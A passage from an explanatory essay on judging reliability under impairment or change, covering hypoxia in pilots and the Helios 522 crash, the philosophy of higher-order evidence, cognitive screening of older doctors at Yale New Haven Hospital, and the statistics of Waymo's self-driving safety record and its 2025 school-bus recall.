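| 40,000 | 18 seconds | 30 seconds |

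These times are probably overestimates, because the volunteers had been breathing oxygen through masks until the researchers disconnected them. Someone who had been breathing ordinary air would have less time. A pilot also becomes less reliable before the time runs out, because judgement has usually been getting worse for a while by the time rational action stops.

### Helios Airways flight 522

On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 belonging to the Cypriot airline Helios took off from Larnaca for Athens and Prague. Its captain had flown 16,900 hours, 5,500 of them in command of 737s. He had been off duty for two days, and his most recent check flight was two months earlier. The first officer was also experienced, although instructors had noted that he had trouble with checklists and lost confidence when something went wrong.

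During the night an engineer had tested the cabin for leaks, which required switching the pressure control from automatic to manual. The AAIASB concluded that the switch had probably stayed on manual. The pilots didn't notice the setting when they prepared the aircraft or during two checklists. As a result, a valve that should have adjusted itself stayed partly open, and the cabin lost pressure as the aircraft climbed.

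A warning horn sounded five minutes after takeoff, when the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet and the cabin altitude was about 10,000. The airline's procedure was to put on oxygen masks immediately. But the same horn also sounds on the ground when the aircraft is not correctly set for takeoff, and the crew apparently took it for that warning. They briefly pulled back the throttles and then continued the climb. The captain radioed the airline to report a takeoff warning and a problem with the equipment cooling.

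The passengers' masks dropped automatically when the cabin altitude passed 14,000 feet. An engineer on the radio asked the captain to confirm that the pressure panel was set to automatic. The captain replied by asking where to find the circuit breakers for the cooling equipment. The crew last spoke on the radio nearly eight minutes after the horn first sounded, as the aircraft passed 28,900 feet. The aircraft flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel, and crashed almost three hours after takeoff, killing all 121 people on board.

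Hypoxia did not cause the first mistakes. The crew missed the switch at or near ground level, and they misread the horn at a cabin altitude where lack of oxygen affects most people only mildly. The AAIASB attributes the misreading largely to habit and stress, and notes that other crews had confused the two warnings before. It had no voice recording of the climb and could not establish when lack of oxygen began to affect the pilots' decisions. The most likely explanation is that an ordinary error let the oxygen fall, which then made it harder for the crew to correct their mistake. By the time the engineer asked the right question, the captain may no longer have been able to act on it.

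### Learning to recognize the symptoms

Air forces try to prevent such accidents by letting aircrew experience hypoxia under supervision, in a low-pressure chamber or through a mask that supplies less oxygen. Each person is supposed to learn their own early symptoms.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of hypobaric hypoxia symptoms between a recalled exposure and a current*, cite an analysis of 656 hypoxia incidents in the US Air Force between 1976 and 1990. Of the 50 untrained people, 94% lost consciousness, compared with 3.8% of those who had trained in a chamber. The gap is large, but training may not explain all of it. The two groups may have had different jobs and equipment, and untrained people who never noticed mild hypoxia would not have reported it. Only 26.2% of the trained crew recognized their symptoms from the chamber, so something else must have kept many of them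 conscious.

*Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure* (Hanakova, Socha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that only a minority of untrained pilots reliably recognize hypoxia, while in some studies over 90% do so after training. In the paper's own experiment, 23 people without recognition training completed two 15-minute sessions, one breathing normal air and one breathing air equivalent to that at 20,300 feet. They reported recognizing hypoxia more often in the low-oxygen session, and they rated their breathing as less comfortable as that session went on. No single symptom clearly distinguished the two sessions.

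Their scores on two thinking tests did not clearly fall either, but this is weak evidence that they were unimpaired. Everyone did the normal session first, so practice may have hidden some of the harm in the low-oxygen session, where they completed about 15 more items on one test.

Pilots can also be late to notice their symptoms. In *Hyperventilation and Hypoxia Hangover During Normobaric Hypoxia Training in Hawk Simulator*, young military pilots breathing 6% oxygen noticed symptoms when their blood oxygen saturation had fallen to 69% on average, compared with about 97% in a healthy person at sea level. They then typically needed 25 to 42 seconds to complete the emergency procedures, but one took 340 seconds. At 25,000 feet, where people have two or three minutes to act, that pilot would probably have passed out before finishing.

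Training of this kind is most useful if a person's symptoms, which trainers call a "hypoxia signature", stay the same over the years. To test whether they do, Tu and colleagues asked 341 military aircrew in Taiwan which symptoms they remembered from their previous chamber session, four years earlier, and then which they had in a new session at 25,000 feet. Poor concentration was the most common symptom both times, reported by 47% from memory and 44% in the new session.

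Those percentages could match even if different people had the symptom each time, so the overlap between sessions is more informative. Of the 161 people who remembered poor concentration, 104 (65%) had it again, compared with 47 of the 180 (26%) who did not remember it. Dizziness was less predictable. Of the 107 people who felt dizzy in the new session, 71 had not remembered feeling dizzy before. In *Analysis of Altitude Hypoxia Training and In-Flight Hypoxia Events*, a study of 213 helicopter aircrew, 44 of the 70 who had reported impaired vision in their last training reported it again.

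People therefore seem to have characteristic symptoms, but a pilot who waits for a familiar one may wait too long. These studies cannot separate a change in symptoms from a lapse of memory. Either way, the practical answer is to repeat the training. NATO allows at most five years between sessions.

### The pilot and the fuel

Philosophers have used hypoxia to ask what people should believe once they have reason to distrust their own thinking. Adam Elga devised the standard example, and *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield, 2015) gives a version of it. A pilot flying to Hawaii wonders whether she has enough fuel. Her instruments and charts contain enough information to settle the matter, and she works out that she does. Ground control then warns her that she is at great risk of hypoxia, and that pilots who do such calculations at her altitude get the right answer only half the time.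 The problem is how confident she should now be that she has enough fuel.

The warning is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone is reasoning rather than about the matter they are reasoning about. It concerns the pilot's thinking, not what is in the tank, so a colleague on the ground with the same readings and the same calculation could ignore it.

Calibrationism is the view that the pilot's confidence in her conclusion should equal her expected reliability in her present condition. She must estimate that reliability without using her fuel calculation. Otherwise, like a cocky pilot Schoenfield imagines, she could argue that because the fuel will last and she concluded that it would, this must be one of the times she got it right.

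Suppose she gets such calculations right 99% of the time with enough oxygen and 60% of the time when hypoxic, and that 70% of people flying at her altitude without a mask are hypoxic. Her expected reliability is

0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.717

so she should be about 72% confident that the fuel will last. A 28% chance of running out over the Pacific is a good reason to land early. The 60% figure depends, of course, on which past calculations count as comparable, which is the reference class problem again.

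The example assumes that, before she calculated, she was as likely to have enough fuel as too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that a reliability estimate must take such base rates into account. Suppose refuelling records had already made it 95% likely that the fuel would last, which is odds of 19 to 1. A calculation that is right 71.7% of the time, whichever answer is true, multiplies those odds by 0.717/0.283 and raises her confidence to 98%. If the calculation were right only half the time, it would add no information, and she should stay at 95% rather than drop to 50%.

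### The case for calibrationism

David Christensen argues that ignoring the warning would be dogmatic, and that setting off across the ocean with passengers would be reckless. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye quotes another of his examples, which makes it less plausible that the pilot is at fault only for what she does and not for what she believes. A student solves a logic puzzle and then hears that someone put a drug in their coffee that leaves people with only a 50% chance of solving such puzzles. Nobody is in danger, yet it still seems wrong for the student to remain certain.

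Roger White stated the view as a rule and derived it from a position on disagreement. If two equally good pilots get opposite answers from the same instruments, neither has an independent reason to favour their own answer, so each should be 50% confident in it. But White set out the rule to examine it, and Schoenfield's *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018) lists him among those whose arguments challenge calibrationism.

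Sophie Horowitz argues that if the pilot were entitled to stay fully confident in each conclusion despite the warning, she could use her own track record to dismiss it. The pilot could do a hundred calculations, mark each against what she now believes, count a hundred successes, and conclude that she was never hypoxic. This is absurd, because a record marked by the person whose judgement is in doubt is no evidence that the judgement is sound. Paulina Sliwa and Horowitz defend a version of calibrationism partly because it rules out this reasoning.

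### Objections and replies

Schoenfield objects that calibrationism does not make clear which conclusion the pilot's confidence should apply to. Suppose the pilot is 60% reliable and mistakenly concludes that the fuel will last, when her readings show that it won't. Should she be 60% confident in her own conclusion or in the one her readings support?

If it is her own conclusion, a good record can excuse bad reasoning. Someone who is usually good at probability might see a coin land heads a hundred times and decide that tails is now due. Their record would make it rational to be confident in that fallacy. In reply to a similar objection, Christensen says that a person who reasons badly and then adjusts for unreliability is still less rational overall than one who reasons well throughout. This is a fairer assessment of the person, but it still makes the confident belief about the coin seem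 more reasonable than it is.

Sliwa and Horowitz choose the conclusion that the evidence supports. Schoenfield finds odd results here too. A forecaster who has predicted sun might learn from an infallible source that the weather data support rain and that her own predictions are right only 5% of the time. Everything she now knows points to rain, yet this version would give rain a probability of 5%. It also seems strange to tell a pilot that she should be 60% confident the fuel won't last when she has concluded that it will. Defenders of this version can reply that her evidence justifies that confidence, even if she can't work it out. That may be correct as a theory of evidence, but the pilot can't use it.

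Much of the problem disappears for someone else deciding whether to rely on the pilot. A dispatcher who hears only her answer can use her reliability to estimate how likely it is to be correct, without judging whether she was rational to reach it.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio disputes the idea that the warning cancels the support the calculation provides. If the readings logically guarantee enough fuel, they still do so after the warning, and it is normally rational to believe what one's evidence guarantees. A calibrationist could add an exception to this rule for people who may be impaired. But the pilot might equally doubt whether she has applied the exception correctly, and would then need another rule for that doubt. Either the series of rules never ends or one of them is immune to doubt, and if one can be immune, the original rule might as well be. Christensen accepts that the pilot cannot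 satisfy every requirement of rationality, and holds that lowering her confidence is the best she can do.

Declan Smithies, among others, holds that sound reasoning still justifies its conclusion. He imagines a pilot over Arizona who correctly calculates that there is enough fuel for a detour to the Grand Canyon, then learns that hypoxia is likely. Smithies distinguishes having good grounds for a belief from properly basing the belief on them. On his view, the pilot's evidence still supports the conclusion about the fuel, and also supports believing that it does. But the pilot can't properly hold this second belief, because an ordinary person's thinking doesn't follow the evidence closely enough. An obvious objection is that the pilot has no reason to take the detour based on good grounds that the pilot can't safely identify.

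The two sides are closer in practice than they sound. Lasonen-Aarnio also criticizes a pilot who ignores the warning, because this habit will serve her badly in other cases even if she happens to be right in this one. The philosophers mostly disagree about where her fault lies. None of their arguments gives an airline a reason to trust her calculation as much as usual.

### Judging impairment with an impaired mind

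Under calibrationism, the pilot must also estimate her own reliability while short of oxygen. If she distrusts her calculation, should she also distrust her judgement that she is hypoxic, and then her distrust of that judgement?

If a pilot doubts that she has understood the warning, that doubt gives her no new reason to trust her arithmetic. Hypoxia also impairs complex thinking before simple thinking, so for a time she may still be able to read a cabin altimeter correctly when she is no longer fit to calculate fuel. This stops the regress of doubt only at moderate altitudes, because higher up the simple judgement fails too.

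Feeling well is only weak evidence that a pilot has enough oxygen. Suppose an untrained pilot notices hypoxia 20% of the time when it is present and wrongly suspects it 1% of the time when it is absent. If the chance of hypoxia starts at 70%, noticing nothing lowers it only to 65%. Her confidence in the fuel calculation should then be 74%, up from 72%. If training raised her detection rate to 90%, noticing nothing would lower the chance of hypoxia to 19% and raise her confidence to 92%. But 90% may be too much to expect in flight, because people in a training chamber know that hypoxia is coming.

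An alarm that detects 99% of cases and has the same rate of false alarms does better. If it stays silent, the chance of hypoxia falls to 2.3%. Besides being more accurate, the alarm stays accurate when oxygen is low. But two pilots in the same cabin breathe the same air, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement with someone on the ground.

Fingertip sensors estimate blood oxygen from the light that passes through the skin, but Shaw and colleagues warn that the readings become less trustworthy below a saturation of about 70 to 80%. According to the Hawk simulator study, saturation also only weakly predicts how badly a person's working memory is impaired. A sensor can therefore show that a pilot is in danger, but not how well she will do her next calculation.

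### Rules made on the ground

A rule fixed in advance lets people do the difficult reasoning while they have enough oxygen. In a hypoxic emergency, military pilots are supposed to put on a mask immediately, then declare an emergency, descend below 10,000 feet and land as soon as possible. The mask comes first because it starts to restore the oxygen the pilot needs for every later decision. She doesn't have to determine whether she is hypoxic before putting it on, since wearing a mask unnecessarily does very little harm.

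Schoenfield's own solution to the puzzle about calibrationism has a similar structure. She distinguishes the plan that is best if followed perfectly from the plan that is best to make when one may carry it out badly. Someone who needs to leave home at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10:00. Similarly, believing whatever the readings support may be the best plan for a pilot who follows it perfectly, but reducing confidence after a hypoxia warning may be the better plan to make. Horowitz objects that if plans are judged by their results, "have a sandwich before reasoning" might count as a rule of rational belief. This is a fair objection to a theory of rationality, but putting on a mask before reasoning is still the right plan for a pilot.

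A rule still needs a trigger that an impaired person can recognize. The Helios crew had a suitable rule and a working horn, but they had to decide what the horn meant before they could apply the rule. The same horn also served as a takeoff warning, which was designed to sound only on the ground. A simpler rule to put on masks whenever the horn sounds in flight, and work out the reason afterwards, would have removed that decision. After the accident, the US aviation regulator told crews about improved procedures for interpreting and responding to the horn. The passengers' masks dropped automatically when the cabin pressure fell far enough, so no one had to interpret a warning to release them.

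A pilot who calculated her fuel while short of oxygen still can't rely on that calculation after she puts on a mask. Shaw and colleagues report that the brain may recover more slowly than the oxygen level in the blood, so even if her blood oxygen reading is normal, she should have someone on the ground check the figures before she flies on to Hawaii.

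## Doctors whose skills may decline with age

Decline with age takes years and may never reverse, whereas a tired doctor recovers with enough sleep and a pilot short of oxygen recovers after putting on a mask. Decline also varies so much between people that a doctor's age gives only a rough idea of their condition. A 72-year-old surgeon may have a forty-year record of good results, most of them from before any decline began.

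Among US doctors who see patients, the share aged 65 or older has risen from just over 11% in 2005 to 22.4%, according to KFF Health News' *When the Doctor Needs a Checkup*. A review quoted by the AAMC, the medical schools' association, found that people's average cognitive ability falls by more than 20% between the ages of 40 and 75, but that some older doctors keep their skills while others are profoundly impaired.

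### Years in practice and quality of care

Patients tend to assume that an experienced doctor is a better one. To check this, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, reviewed 62 English-language articles, going back to 1966, that compared doctors' knowledge or quality of care with their age or years since graduation. Ling (2005) reports in *Does Practice Make Perfect?* that more than half of the studies suggested that performance declined.

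Few of those studies looked at what happened to patients, and a doctor can do worse on tests of knowledge without losing any ability. For example, a doctor who still treats people the way they learned to in 1985 may score worse because guidelines have changed. A course may correct outdated knowledge, but it can't restore a failing memory. A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, found no clear link between experience and overall quality, but it did find that more experienced doctors did better on safety, particularly in surgery.

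### Patient deaths by the age of the doctor

Deaths are a more direct measure, but older doctors may have sicker patients. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) reduced this problem by studying hospitalists, doctors who treat almost only hospital inpatients. They usually work in shifts, so which one a patient gets depends mainly on who is on duty. The study covered 736,537 admissions of people aged 65 or over, treated by 18,854 hospitalists, and compared hospitalists within the same hospital.

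Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues (2018), in *Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients*, made a similar comparison of 45,826 surgeons and 892,187 patients who had one of 20 major operations. They selected emergency and urgent operations, where patients and surgeons have less chance to choose each other. The table gives death rates adjusted for differences between patients. The rates count deaths within 30 days of admission for hospitalists' patients, and deaths in hospital or within 30 days of the operation for surgeons' patients.

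| Age of doctor | Hospitalists' patients | Surgeons' patients |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% | 6.6% |
| 40 to 49 | 11.1% | 6.5% |
| 50 to 59 | 11.3% | 6.4% |
| 60 or over | 12.1% | 6.3% |

Patients died more often under older hospitalists but slightly less often under older surgeons. If the hospitalists themselves caused the difference, one death would be prevented for every 77 patients treated by a hospitalist under 40 instead of one over 60. The difference among surgeons is much smaller, about one death in 330 patients, and there was no sign of it in planned operations. Tsugawa's group suggests that the contrast may arise because current knowledge is important in medicine and practised skill is important in surgery.

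Both studies compared different doctors over the same four years, so neither shows that any individual doctor got better or worse. Hospital medicine became a specialty only in the 1990s, so many older hospitalists may have started out in primary care, while their younger colleagues trained for hospital work. Tsugawa and colleagues consider this as likely an explanation as ageing. If the difference in training is the explanation, today's 35-year-old hospitalists may show no decline at 65. Both studies also put everyone over 60 into one group, so they reveal little about doctors in their seventies.

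Other research on surgeons is less reassuring. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, which pooled several studies, found that patient mortality was 14% higher with older surgeons than with middle-aged ones, but found no significant difference in major complications. The mortality results varied widely between studies. Some of this variation may arise because experienced surgeons can end up with more complicated patients in planned operations.

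### Caseload and who stays in practice

Among hospitalists with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, each extra ten years of age raised the odds of a patient's death by 19%. The increase was 6% among those with 91 to 200 admissions, and there was no clear effect among those with more than 200. Regular practice may therefore protect skills. But Tsugawa and colleagues point out that declining skills could also lead to less practice, since doctors who are declining may cut their caseload or be under pressure from colleagues to do so.

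Caseload seems to matter at any age. In *Practice Patterns and Outcomes Among Surgical Oncology Fellowship Graduates*, a study of complex cancer surgery, the odds of a serious complication were about 20% lower when the surgeon often did that type of operation. That held for surgeons early, midway and late in their careers.

Retirement can hide decline completely. Take 100 surgeons, half with a death rate of 6% and half with 7%, for an average of 6.5%. Over twenty years every one of them gets worse by 0.2 percentage points. Ten of the better surgeons retire and forty of the weaker ones do. The fifty who remain have an average death rate of

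(40 × 6.2% + 10 × 7.2%) / 50 = 6.4%

so the older group looks slightly better than the younger one, although every surgeon in it has declined. Nobody knows whether this happened among the surgeons Tsugawa's group studied. The difference they found is small enough that it could have, and ruling it out would mean following the same surgeons for many years, including those who give up operating.

### Why one surgeon's results reveal decline late

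A hospital can't tell from averages for thousands of doctors whether one particular surgeon has declined. The surgeon's own results are more relevant, but deaths are too rare to be much help.

Suppose a surgeon does 100 operations a year and each patient has a 2% chance of dying. The chances of zero, one, two and three deaths in a year are 13.3%, 27.1%, 27.3% and 18.2%, so the chance of four or more is

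1 − (0.133 + 0.271 + 0.273 + 0.182) = 0.141

or about one in seven. A perfectly sound surgeon will have a year like that several times in a career. If the surgeon's death rate doubles to 4%, four or more deaths occur in 57% of years. A hospital that investigates every such year would miss the doubled rate in 43% of years. It would also investigate many people needlessly. If one surgeon in twenty has a doubled rate, only about 18% of those with four or more deaths in a year are among them.

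A decline is easier to detect over more operations, but 500 operations take five years. Over that period, a surgeon whose death rate is still 2% has 16 or more deaths about 5% of the time, and one whose rate has doubled to 4% does about 85% of the time. That makes 16 deaths a useful threshold if the rate doubled at the start. If it rises steadily from 2% to 4% over the five years, the expected number of deaths is 15 rather than 20, and the chance of reaching 16 is only about 43%. The cumulative-sum alarm can go off before the five years are up, but it relies on the same few deaths.

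Counting a more common outcome helps more. If 10% of patients normally have a serious complication, 100 operations distinguish a doubled rate from the normal one about as well as 500 did for deaths. But complications are harder to define than deaths, and a declining surgeon may be slower to recognize or record them.

Some harm appears only years after an operation. *Surgeon age in relation to patients' long-term survival after gastrectomy* followed patients after surgery for stomach cancer. Patients whose surgeons were 55 or older had a 21% higher death rate over five years than patients whose surgeons were 46 or younger, but deaths within 90 days did not differ significantly. A hospital could miss such a difference if it checks only the first three months, but if it waits for five-year results, it learns how the surgeon was operating five years ago.

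### Adjusting for the patients' risk

The surgeon's patients can change as well. Suppose that 90 of the 100 patients have a 1% risk of death and the other ten have an 11% risk, so two deaths are expected. If twenty of the next year's 100 patients are high-risk, the expected number rises to three, and four or more deaths would occur by chance in about 35% of such years. Without risk adjustment, the hospital would be more likely to suspect this surgeon just for taking harder cases.

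An ageing surgeon is perhaps more likely to do the opposite and leave the hardest operations to colleagues. If all 100 patients have a 1% risk of dying and the surgeon's decline doubles it, the expected number of deaths is two, the same as before, so the raw record looks unchanged. Risk adjustment removes this false reassurance by comparing the two deaths with the one expected for such patients. But a surgeon whose skills had not declined would still have two or more deaths among these patients in 26% of years, so the evidence of decline is weak.

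Risk adjustment also changes how much a success counts. On a cumulative-sum chart tuned to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the survival of a patient with a 50% risk of death lowers the sum by 0.41, compared with only 0.01 for a patient with a 1% risk. A surgeon who does only low-risk operations can therefore go years without providing much evidence of skill. The adjustment also depends on records of how ill the patients were, which may omit frailty that the surgeon noticed.

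### Screening at Yale New Haven Hospital

Hospitals can learn so little from doctors' results that some test the doctors instead. In 2016 Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut began requiring medical staff aged 70 or over to take eye and cognitive tests when they applied to renew their right to practise there. The cognitive tests cover memory, hand-eye coordination and speed of processing information, according to Undark's *Screening Older Doctors* (2020). Staff who pass take them again every two years.

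Between October 2016 and January 2019 the hospital tested 141 clinicians, whose ages MDedge gives as 69 to 92. Most were physicians. About 57% passed without concern, and about 24% had small abnormalities and were due for another test in a year. The hospital asked people with more serious weaknesses to have a full neuropsychological examination (a longer assessment of memory, attention and reasoning) or a review of their ability to practise. In the end, 18 of the 141, about 13%, had deficits that could impair their ability to practise medicine, according to *Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (Cooney and Balcezak, 2020).

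The Hospitalist reported that six of the 18 retired and the other 12 agreed to work only under close supervision. Cooney, a geriatrician at Yale, said nobody had previously raised concerns about any of the 18 with the hospital's authorities, according to *Yale study sheds light on cognitive abilities of physicians over 70* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Other hospitals had different results. KFF Health News reports that Hartford HealthCare, also in Connecticut, found some cognitive impairment in 14.4% of the 160 people it screened in two years. UVA Health in Virginia has screened about 200 since 2011, and the results significantly changed a doctor's work in only four cases. Yale's doctors are unlikely to be impaired six times as often as Virginia's, so the hospitals probably differ in their tests and in how bad a result must be before they act. Some doctors retire rather than take a test,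 and these figures leave them out.

### Whether a low score means worse care

Nobody had reported the 18, perhaps because colleagues missed a real decline or kept quiet about it. Or some of the 18 may have been treating patients well, with habits, experience and good assistants making up for the weaknesses the tests found. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't compare the test scores with patients' outcomes.

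Test results sometimes match a doctor's clinical performance. KFF Health News describes a 78-year-old cancer surgeon who hesitated during operations and needed prompting to move to the next step. The hospital sent him to a two-day assessment in Baltimore, which found mild cognitive impairment, a decline that often but not always leads to dementia. He stopped operating but continued to see patients in the clinic. His colleagues had noticed the problem before he was tested, so his case is weak evidence about people who fail a test when no one has noticed a problem.

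Pooling records could provide better evidence, because too few patients die under any one surgeon to interpret the number. If 18 surgeons each did 100 operations a year, about 36 patients would die each year at a 2% death rate and 72 at 4%, a gap far too wide to be chance. Once a hospital restricts the surgeons who fail a cognitive test, it can no longer observe how they would have done alone, but it could still compare their risk-adjusted results from the years before the test with those of surgeons who passed. Few hospitals have 18 surgeons who failed, so they would need to combine their data. Without such a comparison, a cognitive score is good evidence about a doctor's memory and speed but much less certain evidence about the care their patients receive.

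### The lawsuit

In February 2020 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, sued the hospital. The EEOC (2020) argues that testing only people aged 70 and over violates the federal law against age discrimination, and that the tests break a disability law that restricts medical examinations of employees.

Under the age law, an employer can use age if it is reasonably necessary to a safety-related qualification. Under the disability law, a medical examination must be related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Employment Practices Solutions' *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed* (2026) reports that both sides agree that age is the strongest single indicator of cognitive decline and that decline can be hard to detect. They disagree about whether the tests are vital to patient safety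 and whether the policy is too broad. The hospital argues that assessing older employees individually would be impossible or highly impractical.

In 2022 the EEOC asked the court for an early ruling in its favor on the disability claim, saying the hospital had admitted it had no evidence that the policy made patients safer (Bloomberg Law, *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says*, 2022). The court denied the request. The missing evidence weakens the hospital's case, but it doesn't show that the policy fails to prevent harm. Deaths and serious errors are rare, and a hospital that stops a doctor from working unsupervised never finds out which patients that doctor would have harmed.

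Colvin (2026), in *Yale New Haven Hospital can't ditch lawsuit over age-biased physician test*, reported that the court cleared the case for trial on 23 October 2026. It had rejected both sides' requests for a ruling without a trial because the facts about whether an age limit of 70 is a legitimate stand-in for fitness are still in dispute. Yale New Haven has kept its testing program during the suit, but others, including Hartford HealthCare and a children's hospital in Texas, paused or closed theirs.

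### Testing by age, testing everyone or waiting for a warning

Any test makes two kinds of mistake, and their balance depends on who takes it. Suppose a test detects 90% of impaired doctors and wrongly fails 10% of able ones. Suppose also that 10% of doctors over 70 are impaired, 1% of doctors under 50, and half of those about whom a colleague has raised a concern. For every 1,000 doctors tested, the results would be:

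| Who takes the test | Impaired doctors who fail | Impaired doctors missed | Able doctors who fail | Share of failures who are impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| Under 50 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| After a concern | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |

Testing after a warning sign looks best in the table, but the table leaves out impaired doctors who are never tested because nobody reports them. The 18 impaired clinicians at Yale had all gone unreported. Thomas Gallagher, a doctor and bioethicist at the University of Washington, told KFF Health News that doctors hesitate to report colleagues and that people whose minds are declining are the last to know. Sleepy people and pilots short of oxygen also have trouble recognizing their own impairment, but their condition usually changes within hours or days, so others have a better chance of noticing the change.

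Testing doctors of all ages avoids treating older doctors differently, but it would cost far more, and nearly all the younger doctors who failed would be competent. It would also provide a baseline, which a first test at 70 can't. A brilliant doctor who scores average at 70 may have declined a great deal, while a doctor who always scored a little low may not have declined at all. Comparing doctors with their own earlier scores could reduce both kinds of mistake, though practice could inflate later scores. Quicker tests, reportedly in development according to KFF Health News, could lower the cost of universal screening.

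Testing doctors from a set age focuses effort where impairment is most common, but it burdens able older doctors. In the example, 90 of the 900 able doctors over 70 fail. A second test of the same accuracy would reduce the 90 to nine if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, but it would also pass nine of the impaired doctors whom the first had caught. In practice the mistakes are probably related, because a doctor who does badly on one test due to nerves or poor hearing may do badly on the other for the same reason.

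How unfair it is to test only older doctors depends largely on what happens to those who fail. US airlines must retire their pilots at 65, however well they fly. Yale's policy uses age only to decide who takes the test and then judges each doctor individually, which is a much smaller burden on an able doctor, though a 69-year-old with a worse memory escapes it. An appeals process and confidential results, which Gallagher and his co-authors recommend, would help. So would having doctors who fail work alongside a colleague for a few weeks before anyone restricts their practice. A rise in a surgeon's patient death rate from 2% to 4% means about two extra deaths in every 100 operations. Given that risk, it is reasonable to ask an able doctor to accept a few weeks of supervision, but not to end a career over a test score, at least until hospitals can show how well the scores predict what happens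 to patients.

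## Self-driving cars whose software keeps changing

A company can change how a whole fleet of cars drives within days by installing new software, whereas a doctor's skills may fade over many years. Engineers expect each update to improve the driving, and it usually does. But most of the fleet's safety record comes from earlier versions of the software, so someone has to decide how much of that record still applies to the current one.

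### How far a car must drive without a failure

Suppose a car has a chance F of failing in each mile, where a failure might be a fatal crash. If F never changes and one mile doesn't affect the next, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for a small F is almost exactly e^(−nF). To claim that the failure rate is below F, a company can ask how likely its clean record would be if the rate were really F. For 95% confidence, that chance must be 5% or less. More generally, for a confidence level C,

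e^(−nF) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / F

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet must drive without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures at the rate F.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, applied this formula to deaths on US roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, so the distance is

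3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive the roughly 275 million miles required if no one died. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring a human-level death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. At the time of Kalra and Paddock's study, Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. They concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

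The formula also assumes that F stays fixed while the fleet covers the distance. Over 12.5 years a company would replace its software many times, and each new version could have a different F.

### The Waymo record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo. That is almost the distance in the 2016 example, but it doesn't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. The example requires a record with no deaths at all, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. It compares more common outcomes instead:

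| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The top row amounts to about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, leaves out freeways and counts every crash regardless of fault. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the about 32% that people don't report to the police.

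Critics have questioned how far these results apply. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and Hawkins, in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo says it cannot adjust for the time of day. Its benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a careful, sober driver would be. These objections are reasonable, but the estimated human rate for serious crashes would have to be about nineteen times too high to erase the difference. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been much safer than the average driver on these streets.

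Waymo's crash record is weaker evidence about the software now in its cars, because it combines the miles from all releases. Waymo says that separating them would leave too few miles for each release, though recent software accounts for a growing share. Quartz gave a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months, or 17 million a month. At that pace, less than a month of driving could be enough to show that a new release has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, since that takes about 14 million miles without one. Showing that it is no worse than Waymo's own average of one serious crash per 90 million miles would take about 271 million miles without one, or 16 months.

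Releases may not last that long. If one stays in use for two months, the chance of having no serious crash is 69% at Waymo's average rate and 47% at double that rate, so two months without a serious crash would do little to show whether the release is worse than average. As with surgeons, more common outcomes are more informative. At its average rate, Waymo would expect about 23 crashes with a reported injury in two months, so it would probably notice if that number doubled.

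### The school bus recall

US drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and stay stopped until the bus has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for buses and then drove past them too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this happened. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so earlier miles could not have revealed it.

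The release reached most cars in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the earliest known case on 22 September. That month an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, as WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers noticed that cases were becoming more common and found the cause during October. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

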